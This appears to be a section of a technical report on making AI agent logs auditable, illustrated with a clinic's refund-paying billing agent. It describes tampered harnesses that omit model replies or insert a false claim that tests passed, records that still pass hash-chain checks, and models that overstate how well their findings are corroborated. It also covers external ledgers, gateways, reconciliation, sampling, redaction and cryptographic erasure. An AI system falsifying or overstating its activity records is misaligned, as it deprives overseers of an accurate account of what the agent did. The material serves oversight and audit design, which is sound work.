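*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test of such failures, examines whether someone who was not present during an agent's run can check the record that the harness wrote. It first surveys sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three have only an append-only log that the framework itself writes, and the other thirteen do not have even that. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework with a record that outsiders can check independently, but no person rechecked the judgements on this property.

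They then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks of up to seven minutes each. Claude Sonnet 5 was the model in 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in another 140, and GPT-5.5 in 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

In a separate test, researchers gave a harness called aider a hash chain over its own record, then modified the harness to falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a statement, which the model had never written, that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. This was bound to happen, since the harness hashed whatever it wrote, but a hash chain is the protection that a framework could most easily add.

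Careful reading did little better. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or inserted one entry in each of 115 genuine records, then gave the altered and original copies to readers in separate sessions.

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Unaltered copies it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

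Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records, the highest share, but it also flagged two in five genuine ones. Claude performed best overall but still missed half of the alterations, which were subtle. When shown the original and the altered copy side by side, Claude picked the altered one in 65 of 113 pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing. DeepSeek picked it in 70 of 115, slightly better than chance.

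Missing entries were especially hard to spot. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. Stronger models would probably catch more inserted text, but they can't find an omission that leaves no trace, for the reason Zhao and colleagues prove.

The models also overstated the strength of their evidence. The share of citations they labeled as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. This matters because the same models usually identified what had gone wrong in a run (74% to 91% of the time), so their reports would seem well founded.

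### Keeping a ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer it runs on. Dai and colleagues added a second logger that recorded both activities. One part logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged each program that started and each file that changed. Both parts wrote to a ledger kept outside the harness.

Comparing the ledger with the harness's record in both directions exposed all 28 of aider's falsified runs. The first search finds omissions, which are entries in the ledger that are missing from the record. The second, called the reverse check, finds fabrications and rewrites, which appear in the record but not in the ledger.

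The harder tests gave the checks one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would receive it.

| | DeepSeek runs, held-out records | GPT-5.5 runs, all rules fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Rewrites found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Fabrications found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Clean records flagged by the reverse check | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with later ones | 0 of 84 |

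The detection rate on the held-out records is convincing, but the count of one false alarm is not, because Dai and colleagues reached it by adding exemptions after reading the records. The reverse check needs some exemptions because harnesses legitimately write text that never reaches the model. With only the exemptions named in advance, the check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms came from a final tool output that the harness saved but never sent back to the model.

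For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues committed every rule and exemption before the first run, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. When they compared each of the 199 clean records from both tests with the ledger of a different task, the rules flagged all of them, which shows that the rules were strict enough to detect mismatches. In an adversarial test, a model that knew the check's rules did not defeat a repaired version of it.

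### Replies that SWE-agent never saved

The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same with some calls that contained an invalid argument.

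In the GPT-5.5 runs, SWE-agent's records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%), spread over 19 of 28 runs. The remaining records appeared complete. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues compared with the ledger, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

The refused calls did not run, so in the clinic's case they would have moved no money. But an investigator would still want to know if the agent had tried to pay the wrong patient and the harness had refused.

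### Copies held by the model's provider

An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it to match a false record. The model provider may have its own copy of each call, which the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and both checks produced the same findings with either source.

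The provider's copies are useful evidence and required no new equipment, but they were not always available. In later runs with two other harnesses, which receive the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other. The 708 copies were retrieved within 24 hours, but a patient might complain months later. An operator that wants to rely on provider copies should find out how long the provider keeps them and download them on a schedule.

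A copy of the model's traffic can also contain false results. In another test, a modified harness changed the output of a failing test to a passing one before either the model or the record received it, so the false result also entered the ledger of model traffic. The other part of the ledger had logged the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 unaltered runs. In the clinic, the payment processor's entry would serve the same purpose as the exit code, because it shows whether the money moved.

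### How far the results carry over

All the tasks in *Hearsay* were short programming jobs, and the researchers ran the second writer. They assume that whoever runs it is honest, except where a provider's copy is available. The harness must also be unable to add entries to the ledger or bypass it. In the original set-up, the harnesses could have inserted entries, although none did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues gave the ledger's two writers separate database accounts and blocked every network route from the harness except the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded.

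The ledger may lack the text of a run's last tool output, because the harness may never send that output to the model. The ledger then has only the exit code of the program that produced it. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output. A billing agent's last action of the day could easily be a refund, and the model's traffic would then not show whether the bank accepted it.

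### Choosing a gateway

The clinic therefore needs a second component to record each kind of action that matters, at the point where the agent's action takes effect. Every action of that kind should have to pass through this component, and the harness should not control it.

| Action | Possible second writer | How an action could bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The payment processor | A second processor account |
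| Email | The mail gateway | Webmail opened in a browser |
| Reading a patient's file | The database's access log | An exported copy of the database |
| Deleting a local file | The operating system's log | Administrator rights |

The last column needs as much work as the second. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels among the weaknesses that remain even with signed, hash-chained logs. The clinic should remove the payment credentials from the old script, keep them only at the gateway, and block other network routes to the processor. An auditor should ask to see those restrictions, because the gateway's list is evidence of completeness only if the agent had no other way to pay.

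An outside company's gateway is better evidence than the clinic's own, although remote attestation can show which code the clinic's gateway runs. The payment processor is independent and already keeps a list of payments. *Notarized Agents* proposes that each service sign a receipt for the agent's owner, who then doesn't need such lists. However, an action that reaches no outside service produces no receipt, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. The log that stores the receipts could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would pass every check. The owner can reduce this last risk by downloading the whole log or having services send receipts to several logs. No service had adopted the scheme when the paper appeared.

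Gateways can lose records too. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied a program that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run. It saves every decision to a hash chain before answering, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw crashed, froze, disconnected or filled up its components in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, checked each answer against the chain, and found none missing.

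When the database was set to confirm writes before they were safely on disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the requesting programs had already received, yet every chain still passed verification. A refund permitted by one of those decisions would have gone out with no record.

Saving first slows processing only modestly. On a laptop, one customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second, enough to get through the clinic's 1,024 daily decisions in under 18 seconds. Shaw did not test a loss of power. The clinic also has to decide what happens when the gateway returns an error. By default, the product Shaw tested lets the call run and leaves a marker that no decision exists. For refunds, the clinic should set it to refuse the call, even though a database failure would then stop all refunds until somebody repaired the database.

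### Matching the records in both directions

Zhao and colleagues borrow a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, and completeness, which means that every event has a record. Looking up each entry from the clinic's log in the processor's list tests occurrence, and looking up each entry from the list in the log tests completeness.

1. Fix the period, the accounts and the rule before anyone looks at the records, including how to treat a refund that leaves at 23:59 and settles the next day.
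2. Have the harness give each action a unique reference, which the processor stores with the payment.
3. Obtain the processor's list directly from the processor.
4. Look up every payment on the list in the clinic's log.
5. Look up every refund in the clinic's log on the processor's list.
6. For each pair, compare the account, amount, time and result.
7. Classify each mismatch and name the record that would resolve it.

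The exemptions in *Hearsay* offer a lesson for the first step. The clinic can explain away any mismatch if it writes its list of acceptable ones after seeing the mismatches.

| Mismatch | Possible causes | What would help resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The processor has a $310 refund and the log has none | Unlogged script, lost entry, or an employee using the agent's account | The processor's record of which program sent the request |
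| The log has a $95 refund and the processor has none | Refused payment, late settlement, or an invented record | The next day's list and the processor's error log |
| The log shows $24 and the processor $240 | An altered record, a misplaced decimal point, or a harness bug | The request as the processor received it |
| The log has one refund and the processor two | A retry after a slow answer | The references on both payments |

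Many mismatches will have innocent causes. In Shaw's tests, the chain recorded decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the requesting program's two-second limit. An auditor who assumed that every permitted action was completed would have overcounted completed actions. When the decision program was slow, 65 calls also appeared twice, because the requesting program stopped waiting and wrote its own entry while the decision program was still working. Crashes also cause gaps, but Sharif's format requires an agent to add an error record when it resumes, so the auditor at least knows where to look.

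If the log and the payment processor's record both show a $240 refund, the clinic paid it, but the processor's record doesn't show whether supervisor S-14 approved it. Confirming the approval requires the approval system's own record, with the account and the amount.

### How many entries to check

A computer can match all of the clinic's refunds in moments, so there is little reason to sample payments. Sampling is useful when a person has to open documents or call patients, or when the gateway's owner will release only some entries.

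If a share p of the actions at the gateway have no record in the log, and the auditor picks n gateway entries at random, the chance of finding at least one unlogged action is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of actions are unlogged, a random sample of 300 actions has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one unlogged action. Rarer omissions require proportionally larger samples for the same chance of detection.

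| Share of actions unlogged | Chance that 300 entries include one | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The auditor must draw the sample from the gateway's entries, because a sample from the clinic's log would never include an unlogged refund. The auditor should choose the entries only after the clinic has lodged its checkpoint for the period. Otherwise the clinic could learn which payments the auditor had picked and write the missing records before lodging the checkpoint.

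If all 300 entries have matching records, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of actions are unlogged. This helps the auditor judge whether the logging software works, but it doesn't show that every refund has a record. A sample of 300 from 30,000 gateway entries has a 1% chance of including one particular fraudulent refund.

### The privacy cost of a second record

A second record can also leak private data. The ledger in *Hearsay* contained the full text of the model's traffic and took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although Dai and colleagues calculate that 1.08 times would be enough. A clinic that copied this design would double the places where an intruder could find account numbers and diagnoses. Copies kept by the model's provider have the same drawback, since they contain whatever patient data the agent put in its prompts.

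Matching records requires very little of this data. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the fields the decision rule needs in a second record, and limiting access and retention. A receipt in *Notarized Agents* has six required fields: an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the result and the time. The receipt's body is 234 bytes, regardless of the input's size.

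For the clinic's refund rule, the second record needs the reference, the amount, the time, the result, the program that sent the request, and some way to compare the account. An unsalted hash of the account number would be easy to reverse by guessing. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, with any full text in a restricted store. The harness and the processor could share a key and each compute:

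tag = MAC(key, reference ‖ account)

Here MAC is a message authentication code. An auditor who has both tags can check whether they match without needing the key or the account number. Including the reference gives two refunds to the same patient different tags, so the auditor can't link them. The processor must compute its tag from the payment it actually made, because a tag copied from the harness would always match. Anyone with the key can still guess the account number, so the auditor should not have the key.

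With a 32-byte tag, such a record would fit in about 80 bytes, or 82 kilobytes for 1,024 actions. The processor learns nothing new from it, since it already needs the account number to pay the refund. If the tags differ, the auditor knows that the accounts don't match but not which patient got the money, and somebody has to open the full records to find out.

The clinic and the processor also have to agree on how long to keep the two records. If the processor deletes its list after three months, nobody can later check the clinic's log for missing refunds. If it keeps the list for ten years, the payment data will outlast the clinic's copy, even if the patient has asked the clinic to erase the data.

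## Removing, encrypting and erasing sensitive content

If the clinic removes the account number from record 417 after the harness signs it, the signature and the chain no longer verify. The clinic therefore has to decide how to treat each field before the harness signs the record.

### Choosing a treatment for each field

The clinic can omit a value, generalise it, replace it with a pseudonym, encrypt it or keep it in clear. Reasonable choices for record 417 might be:

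| Field | Treatment | What an auditor can still check | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence number, agent and model version | Keep in clear | Order, gaps, and which release acted | None |
| Tool, `issue_refund` | Keep in clear | How many refunds the agent paid | Some privacy, because the name shows that a patient got money back |
| Time, 10:42:07 | Keep the hour in clear and encrypt the rest | Roughly when the agent acted | Exact timing, until the clinic decrypts it |
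| Account 204518736 | Keep a pseudonym in clear and encrypt the number | Whether two refunds went to the same account | Which patient it was |
| Amount, $240.00 | Keep "over $200" in clear and encrypt the exact amount | Whether the approval rule applies | The difference between $240 and $2,400 |
| Note about the dermatology visit | Omit the text and keep a reason code, "duplicate charge" | How often the clinic charges twice | The visit, and any sign in the text that the reason was false |
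| Bank reference RF-88213 | Encrypt | Nothing, until the clinic decrypts it | Direct matching with the bank's list |
| Supervisor S-14 | Keep the staff code, which is already a pseudonym | Whether one supervisor approves everything | The supervisor's name |

Omission suits passwords and access keys, which no auditor needs. The harness can leave a marker in place of the value so that readers know something was removed. Because the record doesn't contain the value, no one can get it from the record with a stolen decryption key or a court order. But the clinic can't recover it either if it turns out to matter.

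An auditor who sees only a generalised value has to trust the harness that wrote it. If the harness put a $240 refund in the "under $200" band, the auditor would not know to look for an approval. Storing the exact amount in encrypted form alongside the band lets the auditor spot-check it. Generalising can also protect the operator's secrets. *RedAct* (2026) describes a way to publish an agent's trace that keeps the audit evidence but abstracts the formulas, thresholds and routines that a competitor could reuse.

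For the account number, the harness can compute a keyed pseudonym:

pseudonym = MAC(key, account)

This tag leaves out the payment reference, unlike the one the clinic shares with the payment processor, so that an auditor looking for double refunds can see that both went to the same account. The drawback is that a year of a patient's visits carries the same tag, so anyone who links one refund to the patient can link them all. Changing the key every month limits each profile to a month, but the auditor can then find duplicates only within that month.

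With a keyed pseudonym, it is also hard to erase the link to just one patient. As long as the clinic has the key, it can recompute the pseudonym from the account number, and destroying the key would affect every patient. The clinic can avoid this by giving each patient a random code and keeping the codes in a lookup table. When it deletes a patient's row, it can no longer trace that code to an account.

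### Hashes left behind by redaction

Emirdag's draft profile requires records of payments and of access to regulated data to be redacted before they are signed. Each removed value leaves a "redaction receipt" in the record, with the field's location, the SHA-256 hash of the original value, the policy behind the removal and the time. An authorised person who has the original value can later check it against the hash, so the custodian never needs to store the value itself.

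The draft doesn't mention a salt. Without one, anyone who could read the receipt for record 417 could recover the nine-digit account number in at most 100 seconds at the guessing speed assumed earlier. The draft's claim that signed payment records never contain raw personal data is literally true, but the patient's account number would still be exposed. A receipt should contain a salted commitment to each field, which the next section describes.

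### How much automatic detectors miss

When a tool call has a separate argument for an account number, the harness can identify the number and remove or encrypt it by a fixed rule. Sensitive content is harder to find in free text, because a name or diagnosis can appear anywhere in an email, a tool's output or the agent's reasoning. Many organisations use software such as Microsoft's open-source Presidio to find and mask personal data.

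These detectors work much better on some types of sensitive data than on others. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four of them on 1,773 hand-annotated documents. Presidio found 97% of US Social Security numbers, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. But the study recorded eleven types of sensitive data, seven of which none of the four could detect.

Presidio did far worse on *REDACT*, a benchmark of synthetic records by Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), who ran five detectors on 1,000 records, 40 in each of 25 languages. In the most sensitive categories, which include health, religion and dates of birth, Presidio found 7% of the items, GLiNER 42%, OpenAI's Privacy Filter 57%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. The gap was wider for partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, of which Presidio found 2% and Claude 84%. Newer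 language models probably miss less, but a clinic that uses a hosted model has to send the unredacted text to the provider.

A detector trained on one organisation's text may also fail on another's. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a model trained on one set of clinical notes found only 39% of the names in a different set of nursing notes, while simple dictionary tools found 97%. The clinic should therefore test any detector on its own records before relying on it.

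False alarms matter more in a billing log than in most text, because the clinic's records are full of amounts and references that look like identifiers, and auditors need them. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio misclassified ordinary numbers in transcripts of maths lessons as identifiers, so only 23% to 25% of the items it flagged were personal data.

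Some reported results are much better. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports no leaks in 1,124 prompts that its own developers assembled. Even if the clinic's text were no harder than these prompts, that result would be compatible with a true leak rate of about one in 375, or nearly three records a day for the clinic.

The benchmarks do not agree on what counts as personal data. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had a language model relabel two public benchmarks under detailed written definitions. In five categories of one benchmark, including passport and credit card numbers, the model removed 59% to 86% of the original labels, mostly because nothing in the sentence showed what the number was. In the other benchmark, it added labels for many IP addresses inside web addresses. An agent's tool arguments often contain web addresses too, and one of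 these could include a patient's number.

If a detector removes sensitive content just before signing, its errors become permanent. Any diagnosis it misses becomes part of the signed record, and text it removes by mistake is lost as evidence. It seems safer to encrypt all free text and use the detector as a second layer, for instance when the clinic prepares a copy for someone outside.

### Identifying people from the text that remains

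Removing names does not anonymise a text if the remaining details point to one person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to a language-model agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

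These people had published their identities, so they were probably easier to find than most. The same researchers also tested the agent on genuinely redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. It named 11 of the 33 scientists, and nine of the matches appeared to be correct, although nobody could confirm them. Tianshi Li had earlier identified six people from 24 of these interviews.

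Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people whose names they knew, so they could check whether each match was correct. The best of fifteen model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one model had identified. The averages below cover twelve model configurations.

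| Change to the interviews | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask named entities with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Mask named entities and paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

After masking with Presidio, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, since a description of someone's role, project and dates may contain few names. False details worked best on average, but an audit record can't include them because they would make it untrue.

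The synthetic interviews are based on people with a public presence and contain much more biography than record 417, so the results apply better to the emails and conversations that an agent's log also stores. For the short billing record, the more likely threat is somebody with local knowledge, such as a relative who knows that the patient went to the clinic on 3 November.

### Separating the permanent from the deletable

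The clinic can sign only a commitment to the content and keep the content and its salt in a separate encrypted store, so that it doesn't have to rely on redaction. The signed part, or skeleton, is permanent and includes a few unencrypted fields. Deleting the content from the store leaves every signature, link and Merkle root valid.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each action's content with its own key. A master key generates a key for each epoch, their name for a batch of records, and the epoch key generates a key for each event in the batch. With batches of 100, record 417 belongs to the fifth epoch:

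K₅ = HKDF(master key, epoch 5)

k₄₁₇ = HKDF(K₅, event 417)

HKDF is a standard function that turns one secret into many keys that look unrelated. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret from an output.

To show an auditor record 417 alone, the clinic and the auditor take four steps:

1. The clinic sends k₄₁₇, the encrypted content, the skeleton record and its Merkle proof.
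2. The auditor decrypts the content and hashes it.
3. The auditor compares the result with the content hash in the skeleton record.
4. The auditor follows the Merkle proof to a root that an outside party holds.

The auditor can't use k₄₁₇ to open record 418. Opening that record requires k₄₁₈, which comes from K₅, and getting K₅ from k₄₁₇ would require inverting HKDF. Someone who has K₅ can compute all 100 keys in the epoch using only the event identifiers, which are in the unencrypted part of each record. Someone who has the master key can open the whole log in the same way.

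Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the scheme protects other records only when the audit is cooperative. If a court investigating one refund ordered the clinic to surrender K₅, it would also get 99 records about other matters. The clinic could reduce this risk by keeping the master key in a hardware security module that releases only event keys, though a court might order the clinic to release all 100 event keys. The event key for record 417 also opens the whole record, not only the $240.

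### Deleting a key that the clinic can compute again

Cryptographic erasure destroys the key to encrypted data, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those on backup tapes or another company's servers. In the scheme above, however, deleting k₄₁₇ when the patient asks for erasure would not erase the data. The clinic could derive the same key again by running HKDF on K₅ and the event's identifier.

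Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that erasure requires destroying or replacing the epoch's key material. But that isn't enough either, because under their formula the master key can regenerate K₅.

| What the clinic destroys | Can it still read record 417? | Other records it can no longer read |
|---|---|---|
| k₄₁₇ | Yes, through K₅ | None |
| k₄₁₇ and K₅ | Yes, through the master key | None |
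| k₄₁₇, K₅ and the master key | No | All those whose keys it has not saved separately |
| A random key used only for record 417 | No | None |

To erase one record under the original scheme, the clinic would have to re-encrypt the other 99 records in the epoch with new keys, save the other epochs' keys separately, and then destroy K₅ and the master key. The signed records would still verify, because the recorder hashes the readable text. In *PALA-1*, the hash covers the encrypted text, so a re-encrypted record would no longer match its hash.

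Giving each record a random key from the start is much simpler. At 32 bytes each, 1,024 keys take up about 33 kilobytes a day, or 12 megabytes a year. The clinic can then encrypt each record's key with a random key for that record's patient. To erase everything about a patient, it destroys the patient's key and any unencrypted copies of the record keys.

The clinic has to back up the key table, because losing it in a disk failure would make every patient's encrypted data unreadable. But backups made before an erasure request still contain the destroyed key, so the erasure isn't complete until those backups expire. Destroying a key also has no effect on content that an auditor has already decrypted and saved.

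The salt has to be erased as well, because someone who has it and knows the rest of the content can still guess the account number from the hash. If the harness puts the salt inside the encrypted content, the clinic loses access to both at once.

An operator could also misuse erasure to get rid of embarrassing records. The harness should add a signed record of every erasure, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it, but without the patient's name. An outside checkpoint would stop the clinic from backdating these entries. If the clinic erased the records of 40 refunds in the week after a complaint, an auditor could still identify those refunds and ask the payment processor about them.

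### Whether a remaining hash is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Under Article 17, people can have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. Exceptions include data that the law requires the organisation to keep or that it needs for a legal claim.

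The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data-protection authorities, addresses the conflict with append-only records in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). It adopted a draft in April 2025 and the final version on 7 July 2026. Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, but the same conflict arises in the clinic's signed log.

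Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply, or assume that it may keep data for as long as the blockchain exists. It must design the system from the beginning so that it can make the data on the chain effectively anonymous if someone requests erasure. The board advises against putting readable, encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain.

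According to the guidelines, encrypted personal data is still personal data, and so is a salted or keyed hash of it. Once the organisation has deleted the salt or key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the algorithm is still secure and no copy of the salt or key has leaked. The guidelines are more favourable to "perfectly hiding" commitments, described as useless to anyone after the organisation deletes the original data and the secret that opens the commitment.

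The commitments in this report are salted hashes, so the stricter passage on hashes applies to them. A perfectly hiding commitment could match any account number equally well, so even unlimited computing power could not reveal the right one. But it gives the auditor a weaker guarantee, because someone with enough computing power could open it to a false value. A large quantum computer could do this with the Pedersen commitment, the best-known scheme of this kind. A salted hash seems the better choice for a log whose main purpose is evidence.

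Some respondents to the consultation asked the board to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. In its report on the responses, the EDPB (2026) declined, and also rejected the view that a blockchain's immutability takes precedence over the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own system, presenting cryptographic erasure as an operational tool whose legal effect depends on the circumstances.

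The EU's Court of Justice had already made the question depend partly on who holds the data. The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handled the collapse, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms, without telling the writers beforehand. Several of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

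In September 2025 the court ruled that whether pseudonymised data is personal data can depend on who holds it. CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonyms may prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned, depending on the circumstances. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the original organisation could identify them when it collected the data, so the SRB had to inform the writers whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes.

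For the clinic, this suggests different answers for different holders:

- While the clinic has the salt and the content, the hash in record 417 is personal data in its hands.
- The insurer, which holds only the hash, may not have personal data if it has no realistic way to identify the patient. The clinic must still tell patients that the insurer receives it.
- After the clinic destroys the salt and every copy of the content, the hash alone is probably no longer personal data for anyone.

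The rest of the skeleton may still be personal data even then. If it shows a refund at 10:42:07 on 12 November, the bank can find the payment in its own records, and the clinic may still have an appointment book to check it against. An outside checkpoint is less of a concern than individual hashes, because anyone testing a guess about a record against the root hash also needs the hashes of other records.

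### Retention duties and court orders

Some laws require the clinic to keep data it might prefer to delete. The AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months for high-risk systems, but financial rules are often stricter. The EDPB notes that EU anti-money-laundering law requires covered businesses to keep identity and transaction data for at least five years after a customer relationship ends.

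Emirdag's profile gives every record a retention label of one, three, five or seven years, or a custom period, but the labels are only informational. The profile forbids the custodian to delete a record once it has admitted it, yet leaves erasure to the custodian as an operational matter. A custodian can comply with both the ban on deletion and any requirement to erase only if the clinic never sends it anything that it may later have to erase.

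Fields in one record may also need different retention periods. The clinic might have to keep the amount and the account for five years but have no reason to keep the patient's email for more than six months. It could encrypt each category of field with a separate random key, and change the keys every month. The following May, it could then erase all of November's emails by destroying their key, and the payment details would stay readable.

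A court can suspend such a schedule. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. Its duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but it had to keep those already saved. In November the judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations. The re-identification studies above give some reason to doubt how anonymous those conversations are.

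The clinic therefore needs a way to pause key destruction for records involved in a legal case, because it can't reverse cryptographic erasure. If a patient sues over record 417, separate keys let the clinic keep that patient's key while the others expire on schedule. A broad order like the one against OpenAI would still stop all deletion. Only data that the harness never recorded would be exempt, which is the strongest argument for omitting free text that no rule requires.

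### What times, tool names and volumes reveal

Encrypting the content leaves a pattern of activity in view. *Agent Flight Recorder* keeps the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity unencrypted. Suppose the skeleton shows these three calls:

| Time | Tool |
|---|---|
| 10:41:20 | `find_patient` |
| 10:41:31 | `request_approval` |
| 10:42:07 | `issue_refund` |

The clinic requires approval only for refunds above $200, so anyone who knows the rule can infer from the approval that this refund exceeded that amount. A more specific tool name, such as `bill_hiv_test`, would reveal the diagnosis by itself. Even when pseudonyms replace names, the number and timing of records can reveal private information, since a patient whose code appears every Tuesday at four is probably having a course of treatment.

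Most encryption methods hide the text but not its length, so someone without the key can still tell a short standard note from a long complaint. To prevent this, the harness can pad the content of each record to a fixed size before encrypting it. At 1,024 bytes per record, the store would grow by about a megabyte a day, and only records with content longer than that would stand out.

Hiding the other details makes some checks harder. If the harness writes "payment" instead of `issue_refund`, an auditor can't count refunds separately from payments to suppliers without decrypting the records. If it shows only the hour, the sequence numbers still give the order of the records, but the auditor has to decrypt a record to match its exact time with the bank's list. For the clinic, general tool names and times given only to the hour seem a fair compromise, because auditors will usually decrypt the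 few records they care about.

Emirdag's profile does not allow this compromise. Its header must show the exact time of each action, and blurring that time later would break the chain. The EDPB counts event logs and other metadata as personal data when they make someone identifiable, and expects organisations to set a retention period for them too.

The clinic can also remove this metadata once the last retention period for a day's records ends. It can then delete that day's entire skeleton, keeping only the signed root and the final link needed for the next day's first record. Neither contains times or tool names from that day. After the deletion, the clinic can no longer prove anything about an individual record from that day unless someone else has kept the record and its inclusion proof.

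## Showing an auditor selected parts of a signed record

The keys from the previous section open a whole record, including the account number and the note about the dermatology visit. Suppose the insurer only needs to know that a supervisor approved the $240 refund. The clinic can't black out the rest, because that would invalidate an ordinary signature.

The simplest cure is to sign a separate salted commitment for each sensitive field, instead of one for all the arguments. The clinic can then hand over the signed record with the salts and values of the chosen fields only. Each commitment also covers the field's name:

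hash of a field = H(salt ‖ name ‖ value)

Including each field's name in its hash prevents the clinic from presenting one field as another. Suppose a record contains both the amount a patient asked for, $24, and the amount the agent paid, $240. Without names in the hashes, the clinic could show the auditor the $24 and claim it was the amount paid.

In record 417, the sequence number, the tool and the agent's version can stay in clear. The harness commits to eight other fields.

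| Field | Value | What the insurer receives |
|---|---|---|
| `account` | 204518736 | Hash only |
| `amount` | $240.00 | Value and salt |
| `note` | "charged twice, dermatology visit, 3 November" | Hash only |
| `bank_reference` | RF-88213 | Hash only |
| `paid_at` | 10:42:07 | Value and salt |
| `approved_by` | S-14 | Value and salt |
| `approved_at` | 10:41:52 | Value and salt |
| `approved_for` | $240.00 and the hash of `account` | Value and salt |

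The insurer checks the signature, hashes each of the five opened fields and checks that each hash appears in the signed record. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an IETF standard known as SD-JWT, warns about software that skips the hashing and just reads the opened values. The clinic could send a false amount, such as $24, and such software would not detect it. The inclusion proof for record 417 stays the same whichever fields the clinic opens, because the harness built the tree from records that contain only the hashes.

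The last row lets the insurer confirm, without seeing the account number, that the supervisor approved a refund to the account in the payment record. The harness commits to the account number with a hash when it asks for approval and uses the same hash in the payment record, so the insurer only has to compare the two hashes. But the approval system must compute the hash itself from the account number on the supervisor's screen. Otherwise, the harness could attach the hash to an approval that S-14 gave for another patient.

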